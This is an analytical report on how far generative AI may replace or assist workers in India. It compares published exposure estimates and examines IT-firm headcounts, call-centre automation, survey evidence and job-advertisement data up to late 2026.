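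Exports bring in 83.5% of the Indian tech industry's revenue, according to DQIndia, and The Irish Times puts India's share of the global outsourcing market at 52%. Nasscom estimates BPM revenue at $59 billion for the 2026 financial year, up from $55 billion, according to India Business & Trade's *Beyond code*. If an American bank replaces its Indian contractor's helpline staff with software, India loses export income as well as jobs, whereas the savings stay in India when an Indian retailer automates its own helpline.

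### A call-centre job, task by task

NITI Aayog describes the work of first-line agents, who take a customer's initial query and pass on what they can't resolve. In online retail, most queries are about orders, returns, refunds and deliveries. On an IT helpdesk, the agent sorts requests, sets up accounts, installs software and fixes simple faults.

NITI Aayog and The Irish Times, both writing in October 2025, give a fairly detailed picture of what AI could do by then:

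| Task | What AI agents could do by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sorting requests and passing them on | All of it, in NITI Aayog's judgement |
| Orders, returns, refunds and deliveries | Most queries |
| Accounts, file access and basic IT faults | All of it, in NITI Aayog's judgement |
| Recommending products | Done by text chatbots, in English and Hindi |
| Taking a new customer's requirements by phone | Done by a voice agent at one advertising agency |
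| Unusual questions | Some chatbots gave up |
| Angry customers | Many chatbots passed them to a person, but some could cope |
| Checking calls for quality | Taken over by AI tools at some firms |

A Reuters reporter tried several LimeChat chatbots, and they handled most routine shopping questions well. One failed when the reporter asked for proof of the seller's claim that a million medical professionals trusted its products. The voice agent, Neha, asked about budget and target markets and promised to email the details. AI models have improved a great deal in the year since, so such agents can now do at least this much.

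The 2023 scoring method is a poor fit for call-centre work because its list of automatable activities leaves out dealing with the public and calming people down, regardless of how well software can do them. Mamaearth, an Indian personal-care brand, told Reuters that its chatbot could sometimes handle an agitated customer. If Sengupta's team kept the 2023 list, its scores for call-centre jobs are probably too low.

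However, a chatbot's share of queries can be larger than its share of the work. LimeChat says its bots handle 70% of customer complaints. Suppose a call centre gets 100 queries, and 70 are simple ones that take three minutes each, while the other 30 take ten minutes each. The simple queries take 210 of the 510 minutes, so a bot that answers all of them does 41% of the work.

With a 50% cut-off, those agents would still count as complemented, but their employer might need fewer of them. An analyst's remaining tasks are hard to hand to someone else because they depend on knowing a particular company or client, whereas call-centre queries go to whoever is free. If the bot does 41% of the work and the number of queries stays the same, 59 agents can do what 100 did. In jobs like this, AI can eliminate many positions without being able to do most of any one person's work.

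### Does AI help support workers or replace them?

The best-known evidence that AI can help customer-support workers is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,179 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and the agents decided whether to use them.

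Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled barely improved. The economists suggest the assistant spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. Customers were also friendlier, and fewer agents quit.

NITI Aayog cites what appears to be this study as a case in which AI raised productivity and "no jobs were cut". But the experiment was designed to measure agents' output, not how many agents the company would need in the long run. When agents resolve 14% more issues per hour, 88 of them can do the work of 100. Whether the other 12 keep their jobs depends on whether the company finds more work for them.

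The study also tested AI that helps a person answer, whereas a chatbot like LimeChat's answers by itself. This difference matters most for beginners, who benefit most from AI assistance but would normally start on the simple queries that a chatbot takes over first.

Plenty of companies have handed support work to AI, though most of the numbers come from people who sell the software or run the companies. Gupta claims that LimeChat has helped automate 5,000 jobs across India. Some of those may be jobs that clients never created, since Mamaearth told Reuters that the main attraction was serving more customers without endlessly adding staff. Rohit Agarwal, co-founder of a staffing firm in Jaipur, guesses in Nearshore Americas that around 40% of Indian call-centre operations are automated.

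The founder of The Media Ant, the Bengaluru advertising agency that uses Neha, told Reuters that the voice agent had replaced a six-person call centre and that other bots had replaced 15 salespeople. The agency had cut its workforce by 40% in a year, to about 100, which implies roughly 67 lost jobs. The founder attributed 21 of those, about a third, to the bots.

Some companies have partly reversed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used chatbots to help cut thousands of jobs, then started rehiring human agents. According to NITI Aayog, Klarna admitted that relying only on chatbots had made its service worse. Klarna's experience is hard to reconcile with NITI Aayog's view that AI can already replace a first-line IT support agent "seamlessly". In a 2024 survey of 1,000 Indians by the consultancy EY, 78% preferred online platforms that offer human support. But companies can offer that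 with far fewer people than they employ now. Gupta expects clients to keep only a very small team for unhappy customers.

AI can also bring call-centre work to India. NITI Aayog reports that large customer-service companies are adding jobs there because software can now translate speech and soften accents during a call, so Indian staff can take calls that companies used to keep in or near the customer's country.

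## Do other estimates for India agree?

Published estimates of the share of Indian work that generative AI could take over range from under 3% to 24%. They differ mostly because they measure different things: tasks or jobs, all workers or only those outside farming, what AI could do or how many people an industry will employ in 2031. Three studies of Indian survey data measure something close to what Goldman Sachs calls jobs at risk. Expressed as shares of non-farm jobs, as in the bank's estimate, their results are about 5%, 6–7% and 20–21%, compared with the bank's 8–12%.

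### Figures that look alike but aren't

In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that 11–12% of all work in India, including farming, was exposed to AI. Its new range of 8–12% is a share of non-farm jobs only. Measured on the same base, the bank's estimate of exposed work has fallen since 2023.

India came last in the bank's 2023 ranking of countries, just below Kenya and Vietnam, according to *Technology transformation*, a Business Standard editorial published that April. The editorial correctly describes the 11–12% as a share of work, but then warns of "an 11-12 per cent reduction in employment opportunities". Employment opportunities would fall that much only if employers cut one job for every job's worth of work that AI could do.

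In January 2025, EY estimated that AI could fully automate 24% of tasks and enhance another 42% (*Unlocking productivity gains, GenAI to transform 38 million jobs by 2030*, press release, 2025). EY analysed more than 10,000 tasks, judging how much generative AI could affect each one, how much human oversight it needs and how often people do it. The 24% is well above Goldman Sachs's 9–17%, but EY does not explain in the release whether it weighted tasks by how many Indians do them, so readers cannot convert the 24% into a share of India's work. If the tasks were unweighted, an actuary's would count as much as a bricklayer's, which would exaggerate the importance of office work.

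EY's *The AIdea of India* (2025) also forecasts that AI will "transform" 38 million jobs by 2030. That is about 11% of the 351 million non-farm workers, but it falls within Goldman Sachs's range only by coincidence, because people may well keep jobs that AI transforms. Goldman Sachs's comparable figure is the 50–60% of non-farm jobs, or 176–211 million, that AI could either replace or complement. EY's number may be so much lower because it covers only the organised sector, roughly India's formal businesses. The report gives the number alongside a productivity forecast for that sector. EY also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in companies expecting large and rapid changes.

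### A forecast for two groups of workers

NITI Aayog's October 2025 roadmap, prepared with Boston Consulting Group and Nasscom, forecasts total employment rather than the number of jobs that AI could do. India had 7.5–8 million tech workers in 2023, including those outside the tech industry. By 2031, that number falls to 6 million in the roadmap's decline scenario and rises to 10 million in its growth scenario. The number of customer-service workers, initially 2–2.5 million, falls to 1.8 million or rises to 3.1 million.

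The tech forecast depends on how fast the industry's sales grow compared with its sales per employee. NITI Aayog expects IT services to grow by 3–9% a year, and the price clients pay per full-time employee to rise by 5–8% a year, partly because AI makes each employee more productive. If sales grow by 3% a year and the price per employee by 6.5%, the workforce shrinks by about 3.3% a year, from 7.75 million to about 5.9 million after eight years. If sales grow by 9% and the price per employee by 5.5%, it grows to about 10 million. These growth rates are illustrative, but the two scenarios differ more in how much work Indian firms sell than in how much AI raises output per worker.

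In the decline scenario, the two groups lose 1.7–2.7 million jobs between them. That is about a fifth to a quarter of their 2023 total, but less than 1% of India's non-farm jobs. This loss isn't directly comparable with the 28–42 million jobs that Goldman Sachs estimates are at risk, because it covers only two groups and because new business offsets some of the losses.

Two of NITI Aayog's other numbers are questionable. A foreword contrasts losing 1.5 million tech jobs with creating "up to 4 million new opportunities", but 4 million is the gap between the two scenarios (10 million minus 6 million), and growth from the 2023 level would be 2–2.5 million. The roadmap also puts tech services at 13% of India's total workforce, but 8 million people are about 1.3% of it.

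### How researchers score a job

The studies closest to Goldman Sachs's rely on published indices that score each occupation's exposure to AI. One of the most widely used, by Edward Felten and colleagues (2021), starts from human abilities rather than tasks. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describe how it works. Raters judged how closely each of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, relates to ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition. The ten ratings add up to the ability's own exposure to AI. An occupation's score is then a weighted average over all 52 abilities:

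*exposure = sum of (ability's exposure × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)*

Prevalence (how common the ability is in that occupation) and importance (how much the work depends on it) both come from O\*NET. The result ranks occupations against each other but does not give the share of a job that AI could do.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judge, for each task in an occupation, whether access to a language model would let a person finish in half the time or less. An occupation's score depends on how many of its tasks meet this threshold, and a common version also gives credit for tasks that would need extra software built around the model. Unlike Goldman Sachs's 2023 method, this one has no limit on difficulty, so legal research counts if AI halves the time it takes, however hard it is. A high score could mean either that each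 worker will produce twice as much or that the employer will need half as many workers.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published its own index in 2025 with a Polish research institute. According to *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), the index scores nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations for exposure to AI, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling. It then grades each occupation by the average score of its tasks and how much those scores vary. Suppose every task in one job scores 0.6, while half the tasks in another score 0.9 and half score 0.3. Both jobs average 0.6, but the second has more left for a person to do. The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four levels. Jobs in level 4 have the highest scores and the least variation, so they are the easiest to automate,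 while AI is more likely to help people in levels 1 and 2.

Gmyrek and colleagues cite an American study in which demand for labour fell as workers' average exposure rose, but increased when the exposure was spread less evenly across their tasks.

The Felten, Eloundou and ILO indices rank Indian occupations in much the same order. Mishra (2026), in *The Privilege of Exposure*, applied all three to 130 occupational groups in the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS). The rank correlation was 0.92 between the Felten and Eloundou indices and 0.81–0.83 between each of those and the ILO's. The divide between physical and desk work probably accounts for some of that agreement.

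The rankings also correlate with actual use of AI. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with an index of how people use AI at work, published by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's index had a correlation of 0.76 with Felten's index and 0.84 with Eloundou's.

Goldman Sachs's 2023 scores could be an exception. When Pizzinelli and colleagues reconstructed them from the bank's description, jobs that scored high on the reconstruction tended to score low on Felten's index. But they did not have the bank's data or code, and they urge caution. The bank's published results have office and legal work near the top and construction near the bottom, much like the other indices, so the reconstruction may well be wrong.

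### What do the indices give for India?

Pizzinelli and colleagues combined Felten's index with an index of complementarity, which rates six aspects of the work: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, the seriousness and frequency of decisions, how unstructured it is, and the training it requires. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure, but lawyers have much higher complementarity, so AI is more likely to assist lawyers.

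They applied both scores to workers aged 16–64 in the 2018–19 PLFS, including farmers and informal workers. They found that 26% of Indian workers were in high-exposure occupations, 14% with high complementarity and 12% with low complementarity. The 12% is the closest equivalent to Goldman Sachs's jobs at risk.

However, "high" here only means above the median occupation. If AI could do twice as much of every job, the order of occupations would stay the same, and so would the 12%. Pizzinelli and colleagues themselves say that Felten's index is unsuitable for a headline count of exposed workers. The figure also depends on which scores are used. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* uses the same complementarity measure with a newer exposure score and gets 7% for South Asia as a whole, where most workers are Indian.

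Two studies that apply ILO scores to Indian survey data find far fewer replaceable jobs. In *GenAI and the Future of Work in India*, Mehta, Awasthi and Mehta (2025) used the PLFS for 2023–24. They classed 2.9% of all workers as having high automation potential, 20.2% as augmentable, meaning AI could help them, and 76.9% as manual. The two exposed groups total 23.1%, close to the 20% that the ILO's global model gives for lower-middle-income countries, which include India.

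Mishra used the 2025 PLFS and found about 3.8% of employment in the ILO's top two levels. The figure is approximate because the ILO scores individual occupations, while the survey records only broader groups. For example, if one of a group's four occupations was in the top two levels, Mishra counted a quarter of the group's workers, although the real share could be higher or lower. Among graduates, the figure was 16.6%, which fits Goldman Sachs's view that the risk is concentrated in office work.

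| Source | Date | What is counted | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | July 2026 | Jobs AI could largely do | Non-farm jobs | 8–12% |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Work AI could do | All work | 11–12% |
| Pizzinelli and colleagues | October 2023 | Jobs with above-median exposure and below-median complementarity | Workers aged 16–64, 2018–19 | 12% |
| ILO index, quoted by Gmyrek and colleagues | 2025 | Jobs in any of the four exposed levels | All jobs in lower-middle-income countries | 20% |
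| Mehta and colleagues | February 2026 (online) | Jobs with high automation potential | All workers, 2023–24 | 2.9% |
| Mishra | June 2026 | Jobs in the ILO's top two levels | Workers aged 15–65, 2025 | about 3.8% |
| NITI Aayog | October 2025 | People in work by 2031 | Tech workers (7.5–8 million in 2023) | 6 or 10 million |
| NITI Aayog | October 2025 | People in work by 2031 | Customer-service workers (2–2.5 million in 2023) | 1.8 or 3.1 million |
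| EY | January 2025 | Tasks AI could fully automate | Tasks across industries, weights not given | 24% |
| EY | January 2025 | Jobs AI will transform by 2030 | Possibly the organised sector only | 38 million |

To put the three Indian survey estimates on Goldman Sachs's base, one can assume that all the jobs they class as replaceable are outside farming and divide by the non-farm share of workers. That share is 57% in the annual labour survey. The figures from Ahmed and colleagues, who count only people aged 15–59 and use the survey's weekly measure of work, imply 61%. Using both gives these ranges:

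- Mehta and colleagues' 2.9% of all workers is about 5% of non-farm workers.
- Mishra's 3.8% is 6–7%.
- Pizzinelli and colleagues' 12% is 20–21%.

The original percentages correspond to about 18 million, 23 million and 74 million people when applied to all 616 million Indian workers. The conversion is rough because the studies cover different years and age groups. It doesn't work for the ILO's 20%, which averages countries with very different amounts of farming, or for the EY and NITI Aayog figures.

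### Which differences are real disagreements?

The gap between 5–7% and 8–12% seems to be a real but fairly small disagreement. Both the ILO and Goldman Sachs try to identify jobs in which AI could do most of the work, but they use different thresholds. For its top level, the ILO requires high scores across nearly all of an occupation's tasks, while the bank's 2023 method required only that AI be able to do half of the work. No source establishes which threshold better predicts what employers will do. The ILO warns against treating exposure scores alone as predictions of job losses.

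The IMF study's 20–21% is much weaker evidence that the bank's estimate is too low, because it depends on splitting occupations at the median. The study may also classify shop workers differently from Goldman Sachs. Clerks are under 5% of Indian workers in the IMF study, so more than half of that study's 12% must be in other occupations, and sales is the most obvious candidate. Goldman Sachs appears to put only about 2% of non-farm jobs at risk in service and sales, and Gmyrek and colleagues treat shop assistants as people AI could help. India has so many shop workers that reclassifying them could change the total by tens of millions of jobs.

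The estimates disagree more about how many workers AI could help. Goldman Sachs expects AI to complement 42–48% of non-farm jobs. By the same conversion, 33–35% of non-farm workers are in Mehta and colleagues' augmentable group, and 23–25% are in the IMF study's group with high exposure and high complementarity. In both studies, AI leaves well over half of non-farm jobs largely untouched, compared with 40–50% in Goldman Sachs's estimate.

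A low threshold could explain much of this. In the bank's 2023 paper, a job counted as complemented if AI could do as little as 10% of it. The ILO classes jobs with only some tasks that AI might do as "minimal exposure" and does not count them as exposed. Other studies therefore give less support to the claim that nearly half of India's non-farm workforce could benefit from AI than to the claim that around a tenth could be replaced.

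The estimates also disagree about teachers. Education is among the most exposed industries in Goldman Sachs's report, but Mishra says that all three indices score teaching as unexposed. Pizzinelli and colleagues use one of the same indices and put almost all professional occupations, which include teaching, above the median for exposure. The bank mostly expects AI to help teachers, so this disagreement affects its estimate of the share of jobs that AI would complement much more than its estimate that 8–12% are at risk.

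The studies also differ on how India compares with richer countries. Pizzinelli and colleagues put 29.7% of American workers in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, about two and a half times the Indian share. Gmyrek and colleagues likewise find that the risk of automation rises with national income, because richer countries have more office workers. Goldman Sachs's figures for India and the United States show no such gap, which is a further reason to suspect that the bank used a different method for each.

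Like Goldman Sachs's 2023 method, all the survey-based estimates apply foreign job scores to Indian workers, which could make them too high. Gmyrek and colleagues checked this with skills surveys from 46 countries and found that, even in highly exposed occupations, workers in developing countries did much less non-routine analytical work, such as reading reports or solving problems that take half an hour or more. After they adjusted for this, exposure in poorer countries fell relative to richer ones, and Sri Lanka, Laos and Ghana dropped markedly in the ranking. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) uses a separate measure for 108 countries and also finds large differences after accounting for local tasks.

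For India, this adjustment would probably reduce the number of workers AI could help by more than the number it could replace, since Gmyrek and colleagues expect AI to help most with analytical work. Lack of internet access could have a similar effect. In the countries they studied, people without internet access hold about 15% of the 442 million jobs that AI could enhance, whereas most workers in easily automated jobs are already online, even in poor countries.

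None of the indices directly measures whether the law allows an employer to replace a worker with AI. In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) point out that a company audit needs a human auditor's signature no matter how much of the checking AI does. They group jobs by such obstacles, by cost and by what AI can do, but give no national percentage because their examples are not a representative sample. They call for more research specific to India, and Ahmed and colleagues propose a survey of what Indian workers do in each occupation.

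## Are jobs already being lost in India's IT and call-centre firms?

Some jobs are disappearing, but the industry is still growing. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) puts employment in Indian IT and outsourcing at 5.4 million in 2023. Nasscom's total for the financial year to March 2026 is 5.95 million, about 10% more. The staffing company CIEL HR estimates that the permanent workforce grew by only 2.3% that year while revenue grew by 6.1%, according to IANS's *Contract staffing in India's tech sector grows four times faster* (2026). Applied to Nasscom's total, 2.3% is roughly 130,000 people.

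At least four in five of the jobs that Goldman Sachs counts as at risk are outside IT and call-centre firms, so hiring at these firms can't confirm or refute the 8–12% estimate. But if AI were already replacing Indian workers on a large scale, job losses should show up there first.

### Headcounts at the largest IT companies

India's five largest IT services companies are TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Together they added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2025 figure was low mainly because TCS decided that year to lay off nearly 20,000 people, its largest layoff up to then. The 2026 increase was still less than 1.4% of the five companies' combined workforce, since TCS, Infosys and HCLTech alone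 employ 1.16 million people.

The headcounts below come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) and IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). The figure of 4,458 in the TCS headline seems to be wrong, since the article's summary and Business Standard both give 4,258. The revenue growth figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) and exclude currency movements. "Freshers" is the Indian term for people hired straight from college.

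| Company | Employees, 30 September 2026 | Added since June | Headcount growth | Revenue growth | Freshers hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | 4,258 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10,000 since June |
| Infosys | 332,542 | 4,480 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8,000 since April |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | 6,450 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 6,136 since June |

Tech Mahindra added 1,928 people in the same quarter, its first increase in a year. Wipro's headcount fell sharply, and its revenue was flat.

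At all three companies in the table, headcount grew slightly faster than revenue. If AI were letting them do the same work with far fewer people, revenue should have grown faster than headcount. But one quarter is not much evidence. New graduates spend months in training before clients pay for them, and TCS said it had deliberately enlarged its "bench", the staff waiting for a project. AI could also be pushing down the prices clients pay, in which case each employee would produce more work but bring in less revenue.

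Quarterly figures also fluctuate. HCLTech's gain of 6,450 employees was its largest in four years, but it came straight after a loss of 3,292, and its workforce grew by 1.6% over the full year. Infosys had only 551 more employees than in September 2025.

TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro hired at least 26,000 freshers between April and September, not counting TCS's intake before July, but the total headcount of the five companies rose by only about 16,000. Departures therefore exceeded experienced hires by at least 10,000. This happens whenever a company fills vacancies with cheaper beginners, so it doesn't by itself point to AI.

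Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, thinks AI is contributing to job losses. She told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring, particularly among people with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and helpdesk work. She said hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall is down 3%. Workers who are laid off may lack the skills needed for the jobs that are growing.

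Headcounts also leave out subcontractors. CIEL HR estimates that contract staffing in IT grew by 10.1% in the year to March 2026, more than four times as fast as permanent employment. A company that replaces a permanent tester with a contractor appears to have cut a job, although someone is still doing the work.

### What IT firms told ICRIER

The most detailed survey of AI's effect on these companies is *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), from the Delhi research institute ICRIER. It covered 651 people at 620 firms in ten Indian cities between November 2025 and January 2026. The firms included IT services and software companies, outsourcers, start-ups and multinationals' Indian offices.

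When asked whether AI had changed how many workers they were hiring, 65% of respondents said they were hiring fewer, 24% said more and 11% reported no major change. The survey also asked how employment had changed over the previous two years at each level of seniority:

- For entry-level staff, 55% reported a decrease and 35% an increase.
- For mid-level staff, 25% reported a decrease and 42% an increase.
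- For senior staff, 82% reported no change.

The question about seniority did not mention AI. It shows that entry-level employment fell at more firms than it rose, but not why.

From these answers and official data, Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI has slowed hiring without reducing total employment. The survey supports the first claim better than the second because it didn't ask firms how their total headcount had changed. It also asked about the direction of change but not the size, and it counts each firm's answer equally although large firms employ far more people. If six small firms each employed one fewer beginner and four large ones each employed 50 more, 60% of firms would report a decrease even though entry-level employment had risen by 194. The survey could just as easily understate losses, and there is some sign of this. Among firms with revenue of at least 5 billion rupees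 a year, 60% reported fewer entry-level staff and only 20% reported more, a worse balance than at smaller firms.

#### Demand by occupation

Demand had grown most for the occupations that respondents considered most exposed to AI, which surprised Mishra and colleagues. Respondents rated the exposure of 14 occupations from 1 to 5. Statisticians and mathematicians averaged 3.86 and application developers 3.39, while human resources staff averaged 2.34 and lawyers 2.35. Demand had risen for the technical occupations and fallen for human resources and legal staff. Differences in exposure accounted for about half of the variation in demand.

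The demand scale biases this result upwards. Respondents could answer that demand had "increased a lot" (1.5 points), "increased a little" (0.5), stayed the same (0) or decreased (−1), but they had no option for a large decrease. If 60% of firms reported a decrease and 40% a large increase, the occupation would score zero. The bias applies to every occupation, so it can't easily explain why developers scored higher than lawyers, but it makes the positive scores weaker evidence that demand rose.

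The direction of causation is also unclear. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that firms may be applying AI to the work for which demand is growing fastest. In that case, demand for developers would have led firms to adopt AI, rather than AI increasing demand for developers.

In response to an open question about which traditional roles AI was phasing out across the industry, respondents most often mentioned data entry and clerical work, in 227 of about 595 usable answers. Manual software testing came up 105 times, entry-level programming 95 times, and customer support and telephone work 60 times. These answers are hard to reconcile with the demand scores, which were slightly positive for clerks and secretaries. Respondents may have based the demand scores on their own firms and the open answers on what they had heard about the industry. "Software developer" is also a broad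 label, and demand for experienced developers could rise while entry-level programming shrinks.

#### Smaller teams, more output

Survey respondents named the parts of the business AI had affected most, then rated how those teams had changed. The average rating for team size was negative in all ten functions, ranging from −0.15 to −0.70 on a scale where −1 is a modest decrease and −2 a significant one. Software development, which 72% of respondents named among the most affected functions, was among those that shrank least. Marketing, finance and legal, and client services shrank more.

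Mishra and colleagues distinguish between teams that earn revenue and those that count as overheads. When AI makes everyone more productive, a firm can sell the extra software but has no use for extra payroll processing, so it cuts payroll staff. That is plausible for a software company but less reassuring for Indian outsourcers, many of which sell payroll processing to other companies.

In 38% of the affected teams, output had risen while the team had shrunk. Only 11% reported the opposite. Mishra and colleagues read this as AI augmenting workers rather than displacing them, but displacement would also leave smaller teams producing more. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the people who left the teams found other work at the firm, which the survey didn't cover.

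Of the respondents, 44% expected AI to make no major change to the size of their workforce over the next two years, 28% expected growth and 27% expected a decline. Only 10% expected a significant decline.

#### How far to trust the survey

The researchers approached about 6,500 people to get 651 answers, and they describe the sample as not fully representative. People at struggling firms may have been less willing to talk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the study, and the idea for it came from discussions with OpenAI staff. ICRIER states that its funders don't determine its conclusions. Still, OpenAI benefits if Indians believe that AI creates jobs, and the report is in places more optimistic than its data justify, for example when it predicts that job growth will prevail in the long run. The survey answers are less optimistic than the report's summary, which makes them more credible.

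Mishra and colleagues checked their survey results against two other sources. In the Periodic Labour Force Survey, employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24, and employment in information services rose from 731,000 to about 810,000. The number of IT managers and technicians fell, while the number of software developers rose. These figures are the main support for the claim that total employment kept growing, but they stop well over a year before Mishra and colleagues began their own survey. They include only the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised around it.

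The second check uses company accounts from the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy (CMIE), a private data firm. Across about 750 IT companies, wages rose from 37% of revenue in 2020–21 to 49% in 2024–25. If companies had been replacing staff with software on a large scale, that share should have fallen. But it doesn't measure headcount, so it could also rise if companies employed fewer people at higher salaries.

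### Job advertisements after ChatGPT

The World Bank's study of South Asia compares job advertisements before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It first sorts occupations by exposure and complementarity, as the International Monetary Fund's researchers did. About 22% of South Asian jobs have above-median exposure to AI, 15% with high complementarity and 7% with low. These jobs pay well, accounting for 42% of all wages. In formal employment, 60% of workers are exposed, compared with 17% of informal workers.

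The World Bank then used a database of 28 million online job advertisements from 2020 to 2025, mostly for office jobs in Indian cities. It compared the number of advertisements for each occupation before and after ChatGPT's release, and checked whether the change was worse in occupations more exposed to AI. The calculation removes permanent differences between occupations, such as developer jobs always being advertised more than proofreading jobs, and anything that affected all occupations equally in a given month, such as a general slump.

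Job advertisements fell by about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and least complemented by it, including software development, call-centre work and accounting. In exposed occupations that are highly complemented by AI, such as teaching and law, advertisements followed much the same path as in less exposed occupations.

The 20% is a relative decline. In an example on its blog, the World Bank found that demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to machine operators. Suppose there were 100 advertisements for each job before ChatGPT. If there were then 125 for machine operators and 95 for call-centre agents, the relative fall would be 24% (95 ÷ 125 = 0.76), even though advertisements for agents had dropped by only 5%. The relative fall would also be 24% if advertisements for machine operators had stayed at 100 and those for agents had dropped to 76. The figure therefore doesn't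 mean that a quarter of call-centre jobs disappeared.

Job advertisements measure hiring, not employment, and companies hire partly to replace people who quit. When fewer people quit, a company needs fewer advertisements to stay the same size. At Infosys, the share of IT services staff leaving voluntarily fell from 14.3% to 12.7% in the year to September 2026. In a workforce of 330,000, that would mean about 5,000 fewer vacancies, regardless of what AI can do.

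A more serious problem is that ChatGPT came out just as the pandemic technology boom was ending, and that boom had been strongest in some of the occupations exposed to AI. A tech slump would hit developers much harder than machine operators, and the calculation can't remove an effect that differs between occupations. Teachers and lawyers are not a good check either, since tech companies employ few of them. The World Bank found that job advertisements dropped immediately after the release, which fits a tech slump better than AI, because companies take time to test software and rewrite contracts, and the first version of ChatGPT couldn't have run a call centre.

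The study's data end in March 2025, before AI agents became good enough to handle many calls and programming tasks by themselves. The 20% may therefore overstate AI's effect in 2023 and understate its effect now.

### Call centres

The evidence on Indian call centres comes mainly from job advertisements and what employers report. The ICRIER survey includes outsourcing firms, but their results aren't published separately. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2026), a presentation by Ohnsorge, the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, covers call-centre and back-office work more closely. Advertisements for these occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, particularly for younger workers with moderate to good education. Employers asked for AI skills in a growing share of the remaining advertisements.

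Data from richer countries are clearer. In September 2026 Goldman Sachs published "Is AI Impacting Global Labor Markets?", by Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs. According to webindia123's *AI hiring headwinds hit white-collar roles first, spare blue-collar labour for now* (2026), the paper found that AI is slowing hiring mostly in white-collar, creative and technology jobs, while displacement across whole economies remains low. It also found that employment growth in information and communication services has slowed since 2022 in nearly all major developed countries. Call-centre employment is 39% below its earlier trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany.

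These figures don't cover India, and it's unclear what they imply for jobs there. Software that answers an American company's calls in Ohio can also answer the calls it sends to Bengaluru, so Indian agents serving American customers could lose their jobs next. But some of the American jobs may have moved to India, which accent-softening software has made easier, so the 39% gap could include work that Indian call centres gained. "Below trend" also means below what employment would have been if earlier growth or decline had continued, not below its 2022 level.

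### Are beginners losing out?

The evidence that entry-level hiring fell between 2023 and early 2026 is fairly strong, because two quite different sources agree. More than half of ICRIER's respondents reported fewer entry-level staff, and the World Bank found that job advertisements slowed most for entry-level and middle-skilled workers. There is also reason to expect a fall, since the World Bank calculates that exposure to AI, adjusted for complementarity, peaks among workers aged 21 to 25. Beginners tend to get the routine tasks and take on work that needs judgement and responsibility later.

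More recent evidence is mixed. In August 2026 the job site foundit reported that one in four entry-level IT jobs had disappeared in a year, according to IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026). That figure may understate the drop, because foundit may have compared only the IT industry's share of all fresher hiring, which fell by exactly a quarter, from 32% to 24%. Total fresher hiring also fell by 10%. If both numbers are right, fresher hiring in the IT industry fell by about a third (24% of 90 is 21.6, compared with 32% of 100).

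The largest companies, however, hired many more freshers soon afterwards. HCLTech hired 6,136 between July and September, up from 1,056 in the previous quarter. TCS expects to hire 25,000 this financial year and Infosys 20,000. Wipro had hired only 1,000 by October but plans to at least match last year's 7,500. Job sites may miss much of this hiring because big IT firms recruit directly from engineering colleges.

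So beginners' prospects may have improved at a few very large employers while remaining poor elsewhere. It is too early to call this a recovery. Business Standard's *TCS onboards 10,000 freshers in Q2 FY27; plans to hire on demand* (2026) reports that TCS will hire according to client demand. The ratings agency Crisil expects little growth in the sector's revenue or headcount this financial year or next, according to Sangeetha G's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

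### What caused the slowdown?

AI has at least three rivals as an explanation, and they overlap in time.

One explanation is the end of the pandemic boom. Mishra and colleagues note that revenue at listed Indian IT companies grew by double digits during the pandemic, then by single digits in 2023–24 and 2024–25. Companies that had hired for continued rapid growth would have had too many people. This explains 2023 better than 2026, because around 13% of employees at the big IT firms leave each year, and a company could shed a surplus of that size within a year by not replacing them. Little of the surplus should remain four years after the boom.

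Weak client demand is a better explanation than AI for 2026. Revenue growth at the four largest companies ranged from zero to 2.3% in the September quarter. Gaurav Vasu, head of the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that annual headcount growth of 3–4% would be in line with industry revenue growth of 2–4%. Headcount and revenue still move together much as they used to. If AI were removing a lot of labour from each contract, headcount should have grown more slowly than revenue.

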